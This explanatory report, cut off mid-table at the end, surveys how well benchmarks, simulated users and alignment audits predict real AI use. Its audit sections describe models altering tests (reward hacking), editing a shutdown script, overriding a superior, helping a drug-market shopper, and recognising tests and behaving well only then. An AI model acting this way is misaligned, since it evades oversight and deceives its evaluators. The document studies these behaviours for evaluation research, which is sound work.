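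Topic labels don't capture a task's difficulty. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to a field from its representativeness, meaning whether it has the scope, context and complexity of the real work. They broke records of agents' work into steps and found that, outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. A benchmark could therefore give legal work its proper share of tasks but include only small pieces of that work. In GDPval, models did best against human experts on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their results fell steadily as the tasks got longer. A benchmark with the same occupations but shorter tasks would probably overstate their performance.

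A benchmark and a real job can involve the same task but provide different context. GDPval's prompts include all the background a model needs, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that working out what to do is often part of the job. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also excludes tasks that need proprietary software or communication with other people, so it can omit much of the daily work in an occupation it covers.

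Topic labels also don't show how serious a mistake would be. When experts reviewed the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they judged roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. More often, the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. A win rate counts each of these as one loss. In the support example, suppose a mistake on a simple request costs $10 and a mistake on a complex one costs $100. Per hundred real requests, A fails 34 times and B fails 26 times. A makes about 30% more mistakes than B, but its mistakes cost more than 60% more in total ($3,040 versus $1,880).

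## Can a judge tell the test from real use?

Property-similarity scores miss any difference that nobody thought to measure. An indistinguishability score, which is based on how well a judge can tell test items from real ones, can catch such differences because the judge decides what to compare. The judge can be a person, a statistical classifier or a language model. If it does no better than chance, it can't detect a difference between the test items and the real ones, though a better judge might.

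### Training a classifier to find the difference

*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to the 1950s and 1960s, when statisticians began to measure how far apart two distributions are by how often a classifier confuses them. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out a modern version in five steps. Suppose the support company has 500 requests from the benchmark and 500 from its logs.

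1. It labels every benchmark request 0 and every logged request 1.
2. It shuffles them and sets 400 aside.
3. It trains a classifier on the other 600 to predict the label from the text.
4. It measures the classifier's accuracy on the 400.
5. It checks whether that accuracy is higher than guessing would plausibly give.

With 400 requests set aside, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(1 ÷ (4 × 400)), or 2.5 points. Guessing would score above 54% only about one time in twenty, so a higher figure is good evidence that the two collections differ. With 10,000 requests, the threshold drops to about 50.8%, which is low enough to flag differences that hardly matter. The company therefore learns more from the accuracy itself than from a pass or fail. Reading the requests that the classifier identified most confidently also often shows how the collections differ.

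Even a perfect classifier has a limit. Its best strategy is to assign each request to the collection where that kind of request is more common. When half the items come from each source,

best possible accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) ÷ 2,

so the support benchmark's distance of 0.4 allows 70%, the accuracy of the judge described earlier who called every simple request "benchmark" and every complex one "real". Statisticians call this ideal judge the Bayes classifier, and most practical classifiers try to approximate it, as *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) points out.

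Because real classifiers fall short of the ideal, the formula gives only a minimum distance. A classifier that is reliably right 60% of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.2, but it could be much larger. This is a serious drawback for the company, which needs a maximum distance to limit how far a benchmark's success rate can be from the true one. If a judge finds no difference between the test and real use, it may be a poor judge that makes the test look more realistic than it is.

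Small samples make the problem worse. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes classifier tests as unsuitable for small data sets, because the evaluator has to hold back part of the data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab likewise point out that a more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training items, which leaves fewer for testing.

### The realism win rate

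A record of an AI agent at work can run to tens of thousands of words, and an evaluator may have only a few dozen real ones, far too few to train a classifier. A language model can judge whether a record comes from a test or real use without special training. Researchers mostly use such judges to check alignment audits, which test whether a model, called the target, will misbehave. Another model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the target's tool calls. Petri is an open-source program for running these audits.

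The main worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the audit and misbehave in real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) therefore studied how easily a model can tell audits from real use. They paired each audit transcript with every transcript in a set from real use, told a judge that one of the two came from a test, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the audit.

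The ideal rate is 50%, because if audits were just like real use, the judge would choose each about equally often. A rate of 10% means that the judge spotted the audit in 90% of pairs. A rate of 90% would be just as bad, because the judge would still be separating the two groups reliably, but with the labels swapped.

Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits on five debugging scenarios. In each, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. Altering that test counted as reward hacking, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. The real transcripts came from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

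The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's default settings and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on a library of real system prompts (an operator's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases. The judge's reasoning suggests why. When audits used real material, the judge called them "too clean" much less often and complained less about unrealistic users and artificial pressure. However, it noticed slightly more contradictions between tool results, probably because the auditor found a real codebase harder to keep track of than an invented one.

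The target did not hack significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more, but with large error bars. A visible difference between test and deployment may therefore have little effect on the result. The audits may also still have been too easy to recognise. At 32.8%, the judge identified about two in three, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test might keep doing so until the test is much more convincing. Kissane and colleagues call this experiment a preliminary step.

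### Realistic surroundings and realistic tasks

The library helped much less in another scenario, where the target learned that a new model was about to replace it and that it could edit its shutdown script. Even with real prompts and code, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario around a detailed machine-learning project raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it to 19.3%.

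The judge reacted more to the task than to its environment. Environment realism is whether the system prompt, tools and files look real, while task realism is whether the request or situation would come up in real use. For example, a coding assistant wouldn't normally find its own shutdown script left open for editing, however realistic the files look.

Judges can mistake unusual situations in real use for tests. Kissane and colleagues assembled 30 real transcripts: ten of ordinary coding, ten chats in which users made harmful requests, and ten with users in vulnerable or unusual situations. The chats came from WildChat, a public collection. In comparisons among the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked the chats with harmful requests as the least realistic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias.

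An audit of harmful behaviour could therefore score well below 50% against ordinary coding sessions even if it were a perfect copy of a real incident. One solution is to score real transcripts too. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, did this for audits that begin with part of a real coding session. They cut the session at a natural point and let an auditor continue it towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. They compared each audit with 30 other real sessions, ten of which contained misbehaviour, so that the judge could not treat misbehaviour as proof of a test.

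| Transcript | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original real sessions | 0.43 |
| Audits that continue those sessions | 0.42 |
| Audits invented from scratch | 0.29 |

The real sessions' rate of 0.43 is a better baseline than 0.50, and the continued audits almost match it. Transcript length doesn't explain the result, because the rates were still 0.44 and 0.45 when Lim and Neo cut the transcripts to equal length.

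However, much of what the judge rated was genuine, because it saw the real beginning along with the invented continuation, which lasted at most three exchanges. A test of the continuations themselves would show the judge the same opening with two endings, one real and one invented. The judge was also a low-cost model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had written the user's messages and the tool results in the continuations. It could distinguish real sessions from audits invented from scratch to some extent, but a stronger judge might also distinguish real sessions from the continuations. The comparison included only ten real sessions.

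### Making audits harder to recognise

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to close the gap in two ways. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, a copy of the target model explains what makes it look like a test, and the auditor revises it. Another copy of the target then picks the version that looks most like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at every turn and revised each twice.

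The other method runs the target inside a real agent harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The auditor still invents the tool results. The researchers tested this method on 24 coding scenarios and critique refinement on 149 scenarios of all kinds.

| Target model | All scenarios: standard audit | All scenarios: critique refinement | Coding: standard audit | Coding: real harness |
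|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods raised the win rate for every model, but the harness results were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, the two methods together did better than either alone, and GPT-5.5's win rate reached 9%.

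The rows are not directly comparable because each model judged its own audits. Opus 4.8's figures may be low because it is better at detecting audits than Sonnet 4.6, not because its audits were worse. Using the target as judge makes sense for finding out what that target could notice. But copies of the target also chose the drafts, so refinement might only make the audits more convincing to that one model. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.5 judge Opus 4.8's coding audits and Opus 4.8 judge GPT-5.5's. The rates changed, but both methods still beat the standard audit.

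To separate the effect of the surroundings from that of the task, they also took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. The judge compared each simulation with the original session, so both transcripts had the same ordinary task. Critique refinement raised the win rate for all four models and the harness raised it for three, but the best single method still left Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20%. Since the task was identical, the judge must have been reacting to the simulated work and tool results. Strange tasks are therefore only part of the reason models recognise audits.

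### The cost of a more realistic audit

Refinement can make an audit more realistic by removing what it was supposed to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two models score how faithfully each audit carried out its instructions, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5 as the target, this adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with refinement. Sixteen rounds of refinement raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 34%, but its adherence score fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

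One audit put GPT-5.5 in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station. In the standard version, the model found evidence that the company was falsifying its reports, and a director ordered it to cancel an alert to the regulator. It eventually overrode him and sent another alert. In the refined version, no emissions limit had been exceeded, the plant manager was available, and nobody ordered the model to do anything. It raised one alert through the proper channel and wrote up its findings. The refined version is much more believable, but it doesn't test what GPT-5.5 does when its superiors order it to keep quiet.

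Adherence fell most for GPT-5.5 because of the critiques it wrote. These mentioned the specific purpose of the audit about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's, and adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead. Realism also improved in scenarios where refinement had hardly reduced adherence, so the gains do not come only from dropping what the audit was meant to test.

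The models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. In another scenario, Sonnet 4.6 acted as a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. When the system prompt said so openly and the user asked bluntly for MDMA, the model refused nine times. When the prompt read like ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a normal customer, the model searched for sellers and ranked them, recognising only one turn later that it should have refused. Across all scenarios, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. These results do not isolate the effect of realism, because refinement changed the user's requests as well as the audit's realism. A model may comply with a subtler request because it no longer suspects a test or because the harm is harder to see.

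### The order of the transcripts

In August 2026, Achu Menon, mentored by Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire, showed that the realism win rate can be fragile. Menon compared ten Petri audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, with ten real technical conversations. Two judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, evaluated every pair in both orders, three times each.

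Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both favoured whichever transcript came second. An audit's win rate was 30 to 43 points higher in second place than in first when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher when Opus 4.5 was. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but called the same audit "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

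Menon recommends showing each pair in both orders, which is necessary but doesn't fully remove the effect of position. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript as real in 40% of pairs, regardless of content, and correctly identifies the audit in the rest. The judge then picks the audit as real 40% of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first. The balanced rate is 20%, even though the audit's content never fooled the judge. A judge that always picks the second transcript would give every test a perfect 50%.

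On this simple model, half of the gap between the win rates in the two positions is an artefact that remains after balancing. For Opus 4.5, that would be 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points out of balanced win rates of 4.4% to 7%, or at least half of its apparent realism. For Sonnet 4.5, it would be 15 to 21.5 points out of 28% to 45%. Evaluators can check for this by publishing the win rate for each position, or by counting a win only if the judge prefers the audit in both orders.

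Menon also asked the same judges to rate each transcript on its own, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real). No audit's average rating exceeded that of any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%, far below the 28% to 45% and 4.4% to 7% from pairs. The judges therefore did worse with pairs, whereas an ideal judge would do at least as well with them, because it has more to read and knows that exactly one of the two transcripts is real. Part of the gap may come from the calculation. Menon averaged three ratings of each transcript, which removes some of the judge's random errors, but counted every verdict on a pair separately.

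The study used only two judges, both from Anthropic, and only ten real conversations. Its results still matter for interpreting the rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, because Sonnet 4.5 was the judge there too. Menon found the same bias when the auditor used Kissane and colleagues' library. The improvement is probably real, since the same judge rated both versions, but the percentages themselves are much less certain. In a trial of only 50 pairs from Menon's own scenarios, Opus 4.5 never chose an audit made with the library, even when that audit was in the favoured second position.

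Win rates can also rank two kinds of audit differently depending on whether the judge compares them with real sessions or with each other. When Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created real tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, standard audits won 15.8% of comparisons with the real sessions, and audits run in a real harness won 13.6%. But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it chose the harness version 59.2% of the time. One explanation they suggest is that different transcripts are convincing in different ways. If so, no single scale of realism can rank them all, and an evaluator comparing two methods should compare both with real use, not only with each other.

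### What the model says and what it can detect

Menon also recommends using several measures. Besides the win rate, an evaluator can search the target's messages and visible reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. The evaluator can also have a judge rate each transcript on its own, as Menon did.

Of these measures, only verbalised awareness captures what the target thought, unprompted, during the test. It probably understates the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and think the win rate is closer to an upper bound, because the prompt tells the judge to look for a test and gives it a real transcript for comparison. Their results from an earlier version of critique refinement, with eleven rounds of revision, show that the two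 measures can differ widely.

| Target model | Verbalised awareness (0–100), standard audit | Verbalised awareness (0–100), refined audit | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, refined audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 2 | 66% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 2 | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | under 1 | 3% | 11% |

Opus 4.7 almost stopped mentioning tests, but when asked, it still picked out the audit in 89% of pairs. An evaluator who counted only mentions of testing would conclude that the problem had nearly disappeared.

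Haiku 4.5's results show how a weak judge can mislead. Its win rate was already above 50%, and refinement pushed it higher. By this measure, the audits became easier to separate from real use, since reversing Haiku's answers would give the right answer 83% of the time. The most likely explanation is that this small model associates some feature of the audits with real use, and that refinement added more of it. A higher win rate is an improvement only up to 50%, or up to the rate for comparable real transcripts.

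Rating single transcripts takes less compute than comparing pairs and has no order effect. But Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests, so a low rating doesn't prove that something is wrong with an audit. The ratings also clustered around a few values, while the win rate varied more smoothly and was more useful for tracking small improvements. The library of real material helped on all three measures, which is stronger evidence than a gain on any one of them alone.

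Measures of verbalised awareness need a good judge too. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a human annotator rate 65 transcripts that at least one of their judges had flagged. The rank correlation with the human's ratings was 0.82 for Opus 5 when it scored only evaluation awareness, and 0.16 for GPT-5.4 when it scored about forty qualities at once. The researchers had no comparable human check on the win rate.

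### Realistic items in the wrong proportions

Suppose the support company replaces its benchmark with 500 refund requests copied from its own logs. A language model that sees one pair at a time, and doesn't know what either collection contains, has no good reason to call the benchmark request a test. The realism win rate should therefore be about 50%, even though refunds are only 10% of what customers ask for.

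A classifier trained on both collections would learn to label every refund request "benchmark" and everything else "real". It would be right 95% of the time, the highest accuracy possible when the total variation distance is 0.9. The classifier compares whole collections, including how common each kind of request is, while the language model judges whether a single item looks real.

Kissane and colleagues tried a version in which the judge has to find one audit among many real transcripts. They dropped it partly because the judge could identify the audit by comparing transcripts, for example by noticing that it was longer than the short chats around it. Such comparisons were unfair for their purpose because a target sees only its own conversation. But for a company that wants to forecast its overall success rate, an excess of long conversations is a real defect that the judge should notice.

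The company can train a classifier on the benchmark and the logs to check the mix of requests. It can then have a language model compare pairs of requests of the same type, in both orders, to check whether each request is believable. It should also give the model some pairs in which both requests come from the logs, to learn what score real requests get.

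## How faithful are simulated users and test interfaces?

Copying requests from the logs makes only the requests realistic. In most benchmarks, a second language model plays the customer and answers when the support assistant asks, for example, which order the customer means. The company may also run the test through the API, although its customers will type into a chat window. The simulated customer or the interface can be unrealistic even when the requests are perfect, and the company couldn't tell from a single score for the whole test which part to fix.

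### Does the simulated customer follow its instructions?

τ-bench and its successors give the simulated customer a goal and private details, but they score only the agent. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, scored the customer. They kept the agent fixed (GPT-5.5) and had seven models in turn play the customer in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for each task and tied every criterion to a quotation from the material that defines the customer's role. For example, under the instructions the customer must wait until the agent asks for information, so a customer who opens with his name and phone number fails. Other criteria cover inventing facts, abandoning the goal and withholding what the agent asked for. The User Fidelity Score is the share of episodes in which the simulator meets every applicable criterion.

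| Simulated customer | User Fidelity Score | Agent's success rate | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | $0.014 |

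Using a different simulated customer changed the same agent's success rate by 15.2 points overall and by almost 30 points in retail. Two companies that test the same agent with different simulators could easily think they had tested different agents.

The agent's success rate doesn't show which simulators are poor. Qwen broke its instructions in nearly two out of five episodes, yet the agent did almost as well with it as with Gemini. The most common fault, giving information too early, lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer but lowered it by about 52 points. Early disclosure also weakens the test because, in successful episodes, it saved the agent about one tool call, so the agent passed without doing all the information-gathering the task was meant to require.

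### Every criterion, every time

The all-criteria rule is strict. If a simulator meets each of *m* independent criteria with probability *p*, its expected score is *pᵐ*. With ten criteria, each met 95% of the time, the expected score is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, it could range from 50%, if no two failures fell in the same episode, to 95%, if all the failures fell in the same 5% of episodes.

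The rule suits conversations in which one leaked detail can make the rest unnecessary. But it also makes the score depend on how finely the instructions are divided into criteria. A simulator that meets each criterion 95% of the time would score 81% on tasks with four criteria and 66% on tasks with eight. UserProxyBench averages 5.7 criteria per task, and this varies little across its four domains, so comparisons within it are reasonably fair. Assuming independence, the best simulator meets about 97% of its criteria and the worst about 91%, a much smaller gap than between their scores of 86.4% and 59.9%.

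Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator. If the runs are independent, the 1.9-point gap between Gemini and Gemma 31B has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The grading is also a weak point, because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them, so a misunderstanding could affect both steps. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, but only one person audited a sample of criteria and judgments. In telecom, Jain and Sandhu could check the customer's actions without a judge, because the software records actions such as switching off Airplane Mode. The customer missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and the judge had passed 23 of those on every criterion.

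### Obedient customers and real ones

Jain and Sandhu stress that the score measures obedience to the benchmark's instructions. Real customers are less obedient. Some give their order number before anyone asks, and some give up halfway. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, so it can't abandon that goal. UserProxyBench's criteria would count a simulated customer who walked away as a simulator failure.

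Following instructions can also conflict with resembling a real user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) scores the two separately. General-purpose assistants told to act as users cover most of the task but sound unnatural, while most models trained to imitate users sound natural but cover less of the task. Real conversations score 28.2% higher than the best simulator on naturalness and 8.0% higher on coverage.

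For Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then compared 31 simulators with these people. For habits such as politeness, they used the Dice coefficient. If *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* the human rate,

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*).

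GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48 out of 100. For messages of three words or fewer, the shares were 1.0% and 29.0%, which gives a score of 7. The User-Sim Index averages four groups of such habits with two other measures: how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people at each level of difficulty.

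| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 60.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 75.3 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 71.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 56.3 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.1 |

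DeepSeek had the highest overall score of any simulator but scored well below Qwen on style. The index compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety. If a fifth of real customers are always polite and the rest never are, a simulator that is polite in a fifth of every conversation would match their average exactly. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) addresses this by comparing the whole distribution of behaviour.

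The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, most of which made its job easier. Zhou and colleagues used only human conversations that had passed an automated quality check. In a test sample, that check rejected six of 40 conversations that a researcher considered good enough, so the human results may reflect unusually careful role-players. These people also had no money at stake when they pretended, for example, to return an air purifier.

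### Errors that cancel out

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 τ-bench retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those where the agent (GPT-4o) never succeeded with a simulated customer in five tries to those where it always did. Their calibration error is

Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

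where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the agent's success rates with people and simulators at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is that level's share of the human conversations.

The simulated success rate averages 50% across the six levels by design, and the rate with people in the US was 45.2%. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and in only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

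Some of the gap at the extremes would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the "0%" group probably includes tasks whose true success rate is above zero. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. Its calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%, compared with 50.6% for the first). A company that serves both groups would need a fidelity score for each.

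Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people, where the user was usually responsible. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put too little work into helping customers who misread a question or leave out part of their request.

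### The same prompt on a website

The interface needs a separate check, because a realistic simulated customer can still reach the model through a different interface from the one used in deployment. Wang and colleagues compared the API with the chat websites for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They ran every item in nine benchmarks five times through each interface. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, common sense, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user).

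All seven systems averaged higher scores through the API than on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, but the differences on individual benchmarks varied far more. On the sycophancy test, which checks whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% on the website. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the website, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku by five points through the API but trailed it slightly on the website. On some other benchmarks, scores hardly differed between the two.

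The researchers tried to find the cause by changing the API settings they could control.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden standing instructions on the website | Added publicly circulated versions to the API prompts | Average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points |
| Randomness settings | Varied them for four models on two benchmarks | No significant change in accuracy |
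| Amount of reasoning | Varied it for the same models and benchmarks | Significant change in one of eight comparisons |
| Account or session | Rotated accounts and used fresh sessions | No significant effect, though hidden routing remains possible |
| Different model version or serving system | Not observable from outside | Unknown |

The circulated instructions may be incomplete or out of date, so the first result doesn't rule out the real ones. Adding the circulated instructions sometimes made the API a worse stand-in for the website. On HellaSwag, another common-sense test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on the website and 88.3% through the API, but only 63.0% through the API with the added instructions. The researchers turned off memory, personalisation and, where they could, tools, so the study doesn't measure how those features change what ordinary users get.

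Some models score higher through the API and others on the website, so no fixed correction would turn one score into the other. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) examined whether chatbots validate pseudo-science. In its tests, GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT, in which a model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. API tests therefore correctly ranked the newer model as better but exaggerated the improvement. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the behaviour of one API model reversed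 completely within two months, so a score for an interface's faithfulness should include the test date.

### Finding the part to repair

The support company can find which part distorts the result by replacing one part at a time and keeping the rest fixed. In this invented example, the same agent handles the same requests under four conditions.

| | Through the API | In the chat product |
|---|---|---|
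| Simulated customers | 78% | 75% |
| People | 68% | 60% |

The agent's score falls ten points when people replace the simulated customer, three points when the chat product replaces the test interface, and 18 points when both change, five more than the two separate drops add up to. Perhaps people send very short messages, which the chat product's standing instructions handle badly. The company should start with the simulated customer, but it needs the fourth cell, which combines people with the chat product, to know how far its original 78% was from the truth. With only 100 conversations per cell, each cell's score would have a standard error of more than four points, too large to detect the interface's three-point effect.

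Because testing everything with people is expensive, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for the broad comparison, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The company can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

Once the company knows that the simulated customer is the problem, it needs separate scores for each kind of fault. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about early disclosure, Qwen rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. Qwen's main fault is disclosing information too early. Gemma 26B sometimes claims to have done things it hasn't. The benchmark's software could catch this by comparing its claims with its recorded actions. Which fault matters more depends on the test. Early disclosure barely affects a success rate, but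 it invalidates a test of whether the assistant asks the right questions.

Fixing one part of a simulated user's behavior can also make another part less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the calibration gap for some of the worst-represented groups. The company should rescore every part after each change, using human conversations that it didn't use to design the change.

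## How do robotics and medicine check that a substitute predicts its target?

If the support company tests several assistants with simulated customers and then with people, it can check directly whether the simulated results predict the results with people. Roboticists and medical researchers have formal measures of how well one test predicts another. They need these measures because real robots are slow to test, and a clinical trial that counts deaths can take years.

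### A robot that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether better navigation in Habitat, a simulator that hosted a robot-navigation contest, meant better navigation on a physical robot. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles into the simulator, then ran nine navigation models in the real and simulated rooms with the same starting points and goals. The runs took about 40 hours on the robot and less than a minute in simulation.

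Their measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' simulated scores *s* and real scores *r*:

SRCC = Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ÷ √(Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)²),

where *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages. It is 1 if the models fall on a rising straight line when plotted, and 0 if the scores have no linear relation. Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by this number, not by how realistic it looks.

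Under settings close to the contest's, the SRCC for success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that a virtual robot in Habitat slid along any wall it hit. Models learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles, which the real robot can't do because it stops when it touches a wall.

The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation was highest with sliding off and no movement error. The path score below measures success and also rewards short routes.

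| | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average path score (0.57 on the real robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The tuned correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and room. Oddly, the best setting had no movement error, though no real robot moves perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. Evidently, adding a realistic feature badly can make a simulator less predictive than leaving it out.

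The model with the best path score on the real robot, 0.74, also came first under both settings. Under the contest settings, however, it beat two models by only 0.01, although they scored 0.58 and 0.61 on the real robot. Those two models had trained in a simulator that allowed sliding.

### How bad is a mistake in the ranking?

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. They point out that a curved relation between simulated and real scores lowers the Pearson correlation even if the simulator ranks the policies correctly, and that small errors can change the correlation drastically when the policies perform about equally well. Rank correlation avoids the first problem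 because it compares only the order of the policies. But it counts swapping two nearly equal policies as just as serious an error as swapping a good policy and a bad one.

Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*|. Otherwise it is zero. For *N* policies,

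MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(*i*, *j*),

which is the average of each policy's worst violation. Lower is better. In this invented example, three simulators test the same three policies.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
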